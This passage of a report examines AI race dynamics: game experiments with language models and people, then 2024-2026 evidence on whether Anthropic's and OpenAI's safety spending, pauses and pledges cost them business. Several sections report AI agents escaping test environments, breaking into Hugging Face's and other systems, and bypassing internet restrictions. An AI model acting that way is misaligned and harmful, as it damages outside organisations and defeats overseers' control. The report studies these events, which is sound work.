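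Instructions had an even larger effect. Some prompts described the company executive's attitude to risk, and switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence about how it would act under other instructions, and even weaker evidence about the company that built it.

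### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

In the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each extra competitor pushes firms further towards speed. Neither language model followed that pattern consistently. But the test is weak, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and there were no two-company races under matching conditions.

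Adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share a market worth 4 points a round, while choosing Safe always costs a company 1 point. If everyone chooses Safe, each of three companies earns 0.33 points a round, and each of five loses 0.2. A rise in Unsafe play could therefore have come from lower profits as easily as from the number of rivals.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind. With no description of the executive's attitude, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With the boldest descriptions, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the effect of position is hard to isolate here, as in the human data, because frequent Unsafe choices put a company in the lead.

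### What carries over to real labs

The tendency to match a rival is the finding most likely to apply to labs. Stable restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on this tendency, since each firm holds back only because the other would respond to a breach. Matching also means that one careless act can spread. But players in the experiment saw every choice their rival made, whereas a lab can hide its internal models and its cuts to safety work.

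Leaders of AI companies describe a dilemma much like the players'. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that they can slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control. A disaster at one lab, even one that is losing the race, could harm its rivals and the public, whereas a setback in the game hurts only the player who suffers it.

In other experiments, the whole group shares the danger. In the original version, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes, six people each received €40 and had to contribute €120 between them to prevent a climate disaster. If they fell short, they faced a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Most groups failed, and even at 90% only about half succeeded. But *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change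 social norms*, which had people play a similar game once a day for 28 days, concluded that collective risk promotes cooperation. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication can help too, but the racing companies had no way to talk to each other.

The stakes in the race were also very small. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about £1.04 less each than two who always chose Safe. Even after a setback, a player kept the £2 fee and any winnings from the gambling task. People might be more careful with a company's survival at stake, or more eager to win a prize worth billions. Lab executives also have advisers, investors and months to think, while players had two minutes for each decision.

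Companies in the game could not build a reputation with customers. Unsafe companies earned more in every round, as if customers did not notice or care. If customers had withheld more than 1.4 points a round from an Unsafe company, choosing Safe would have earned more in each round, although choosing Unsafe would still have helped a company win the prize.

Players could not invest in better safety methods. The risk from each Unsafe choice was fixed, so they could only be safer by moving more slowly. A real lab can pay for research that makes fast development less dangerous, and that research may also improve its products. The experiment therefore measures whether people will accept a delay to avoid a later loss, but not whether they would fund work to shorten that delay.

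More detailed games have produced less rigorous evidence. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game from 2018, participants explore how AI and the competition to build it might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from interviews with three people who ran the sessions, so the lessons are experienced observers' impressions rather than measurements of how often players cut back on safety or why.

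## What happened to AI companies that spent on safety or slowed down, 2024 to 2026

The players in the race experiments had no customers and only a few pounds at stake. AI companies answer to customers, investors and regulators, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly slowed down. Their experience bears more directly on whether safety pays, but it is harder to interpret. Researchers can change one part of an experiment at a time, but a company's products, rivals and market keep changing after it takes a precaution, so its later sales don't show what it would have sold otherwise. The largest benefit of safety, avoiding a disaster, also never appears in a company's accounts.

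### Anthropic's growth and its safety spending

Revenue at Anthropic, the lab best known for caution, rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. This growth doesn't by itself prove that investing in safety increases sales. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the figures from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Half-year figures in such filings are usually unaudited.

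The filing also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but caution did not cause it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the loss to an accounting effect, because Anthropic had to revalue notes it had issued to investors as the company's value rose. He puts its cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's spending on safety is much harder to see, because companies rarely separate safety research from other research in their accounts. One public figure comes from its work with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of its revenue at the rate of the first half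 of 2026. This figure probably leaves out much of what Anthropic spends on researchers and chips.

Even an exact figure would not show that safety caused Anthropic's growth. Demand for AI was rising generally. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, went from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic also started from a smaller base, which makes fast growth easier. Two business customers bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Observers widely believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. A purchasing decision by either company could change Anthropic's revenue more than the opinions of thousands of smaller customers.

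A lab's commercial success may also cause its safety spending, rather than result from it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, and a company with that much money can afford precautions that a poorer one can't. A better test would be to tell a random half of prospective customers about a lab's safety record and see whether they buy more than the other half.

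Growth then slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter, 45% more than in the previous three months. Together with the half-year total, that implies a rise of nearly 150% in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. He blames the slowdown mainly on the products, saying that customers disliked several Claude models, another had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive. If he is right, customers cared more about how well the models worked than about which lab was more careful.

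### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which gave military contractors a reason to avoid its products. This case most directly links a limit on AI use to lost business, though the size of the loss is unclear.

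Anthropic's October filing still listed the Pentagon among its risks, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue grew quickly during the dispute, so the designation did not cripple the company. But total revenue can't show how many contractors stayed away, or how many other customers came because they admired the refusal. The dispute is also an unusual test of safety investment, because the department objected to limits on what it could do with the model, and more testing would not have settled that objection.

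### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic relaxed one of its safety promises in the same period. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original version, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. One critic quoted in the essay says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", meaning that it would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them.

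Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for weakening its promise, and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Revenue growth after a company adds a safety measure or weakens a promise does not prove that the change caused the growth. Most buyers had probably never read Anthropic's policy.

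Anthropic made the pledge when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025 and removed it at $380 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The essay doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates alone can't establish that, since Anthropic's models and its rivals' were also improving. But the pattern is what the pessimists would expect, because a promise to pause is easy to keep until a model might be dangerous enough to trigger it.

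The revision also made Anthropic's later promises less useful as commitments. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, only a credible promise slows a rival, and a policy that a company can rewrite is not very credible. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and did later in the year, but its rivals had less reason to expect a pause.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that mislead investors risk lawsuits, so a prospectus has to describe the drawbacks of safety work as well as its benefits. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a new model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

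Anthropic also warned that its directors' duty to weigh the public benefit may conflict with its financial interests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It cautioned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Together, these warnings closely resemble the argument that competition makes safety a losing investment.

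Other warnings in the filing support the opposite view. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its business. It also warned that it might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic. A precaution that catches the problem before release avoids that expense, and the lab keeps the whole saving.

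None of this shows how likely Anthropic thinks these outcomes are. Its risk section took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). They do so because a warning helps to protect them in court.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but would slow development only if the whole industry slowed too. He also reads the filing as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use its AI to build better AI. This is roughly how a firm would behave in the middle region of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where slowing down is worthwhile only if the other firm does it too.

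### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some of the training for its next releases for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

In response to another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause most other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary,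 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

OpenAI's reported revenue rose steeply over the same weeks. In August 2026, the Business Times put its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Neither figure is audited, and the two may not be comparable, because recurring revenue usually counts only subscriptions and similar contracts.

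Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show that pausing had no downside. Astra went on sale between the two figures, which could explain much of the rise. The second figure came out only days after the wider pause began, too soon to reflect its effects.

A training pause also delays a product that isn't on sale yet, so the lab doesn't lose sales until later. Suppose a new model would add $500 million a month to a lab's sales. A six-week delay would lose the lab about $700 million in sales, starting on the model's planned release date. The loss would last longer if a rival released a better model in the meantime and kept the customers it won.

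The returns are just as hard to measure. The September incident suggests that the August pause had not solved the problem, although OpenAI may have prevented other incidents that nobody will know about. Shelving a model that exceeds its limits could also have saved OpenAI from another costly accident, but that depends on what the model would have done once customers had it.

### What the agent incidents cost

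In 2026, precautions failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and their agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The first consequence was that both labs halted some work. According to NDTV, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success.

Legal and political consequences followed. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks with witnesses from the labs in October, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

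The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the whole industry. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in may not have prompted it. The lawsuit could be the largest direct cost, or OpenAI could win it.

There is little sign that customers left, although the reputation model predicts that buyers leave once they notice a cut in quality. The failures made headlines, and OpenAI's reported revenue still rose. In August, Reuters cited one unnamed source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion by the end of July. Its third-quarter revenue works out at about $67 billion a year. If both figures are right, Anthropic's revenue grew little in August and September, while OpenAI's was growing fast.

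This is some evidence against the idea that the market punishes carelessness, but it isn't a fair test. The agents harmed outsiders, so a company that uses a chatbot to answer emails may not have felt any less safe. Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI for a lab with a clean record also had little reason to switch to Anthropic, the main alternative, because it had disclosed similar incidents.

One lab's failure can also hurt the others. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives a careful lab a reason to want rules for all labs. It also reduces what the lab gains from its own care, because a rival's accident could still drive away its customers and restrict what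 it can do.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether the new delay included the one-month delay already disclosed in the prospectus.

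EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that Anthropic delayed only pretraining and continued other research and development. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Idle chips could also cost a lab money. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks at that rate is about $4.3 billion. But Anthropic would lose that money only if it left the chips unused, and it could use them to serve customers or test safety measures.

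Investors seemed to welcome the news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. By comparison, a lab in Gan's main scenario that waited alone for six weeks would lose almost 4% of its expected payoff, before counting any gain in safety.

The rise is still weak evidence that investors value caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and some experts doubted them, but they alone could have raised the price. The announcement also included proposals for new laws, and investors may have thought that six weeks didn't matter.

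Economists who study share prices compare a day's change with the market's and with the share's usual movements. If a newly listed share's daily changes had a standard deviation of 5%, it would rise by 7% or more by chance about one day in twelve. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish their usual movements.

Anthropic also got a more concrete return. It found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report on the announcement. The count comes from Anthropic itself and doesn't show how serious the problems were. But protection against theft is the kind of safety work most likely to pay for itself, because a rival that stole the model could wipe out Anthropic's lead.

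The delay did not win over Anthropic's critics. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Their main objection was to using AI to build more capable AI, which a six-week delay would not stop. A lab can therefore improve its reputation with investors while damaging it with safety researchers, some of whom it may want to hire.

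### Which pledges rivals copied

Anthropic's hope of starting a race to the top depends on rivals copying its precautions. In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's. He also called for the industry and governments to set the pace together, and for the United States to coordinate with China.

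Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). In his view, a lab can delay its own model when necessary, without waiting for a common rule. This works if the lab bears most of the risk, but it protects everyone else too little.

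On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and independent auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, and Gan expects it to do little to slow the race.

By the end of November Anthropic and OpenAI had both let evaluators in, on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
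| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like for a METR team | Depends on what each assessment needs |
| Publication | METR will publish its risk assessments | Apollo Research may describe the limits on its work |

Anthropic began keeping its promise within five weeks, as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. The weakest part is Accenture's role, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

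OpenAI only partly kept its promise. Its agreement with Apollo Research, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), allows six people to work inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and linked them to the Accord, so wider access may follow.

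The arrangement had also caused friction inside OpenAI. The company fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If other employees think the two are right, they may be less open with evaluators, who would then learn less than their formal access suggests.

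OpenAI made its pledge so soon after Anthropic's that imitation is the most likely explanation. What OpenAI did two months later is harder to explain, because by then the Accord had asked for outside assessments and the company was under pressure over its agents. Amodei describes a different way that labs copy one another. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this comes from Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz quotes the account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and likes the idea, but worries that candidates may name a practice just to please Anthropic.

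Labs can copy a rival's use of evaluators more easily than its slower pace, because working with evaluators takes little time away from building the next model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how evaluators could help rivals slow down by revealing a lab's unreleased progress. METR's published assessments will help this way only if they show how far Anthropic's internal models have advanced, as well as how dangerous they are.

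In November Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. He described Anthropic's steps as experiments, according to Diario TI, and called for binding laws because a single company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger the public.
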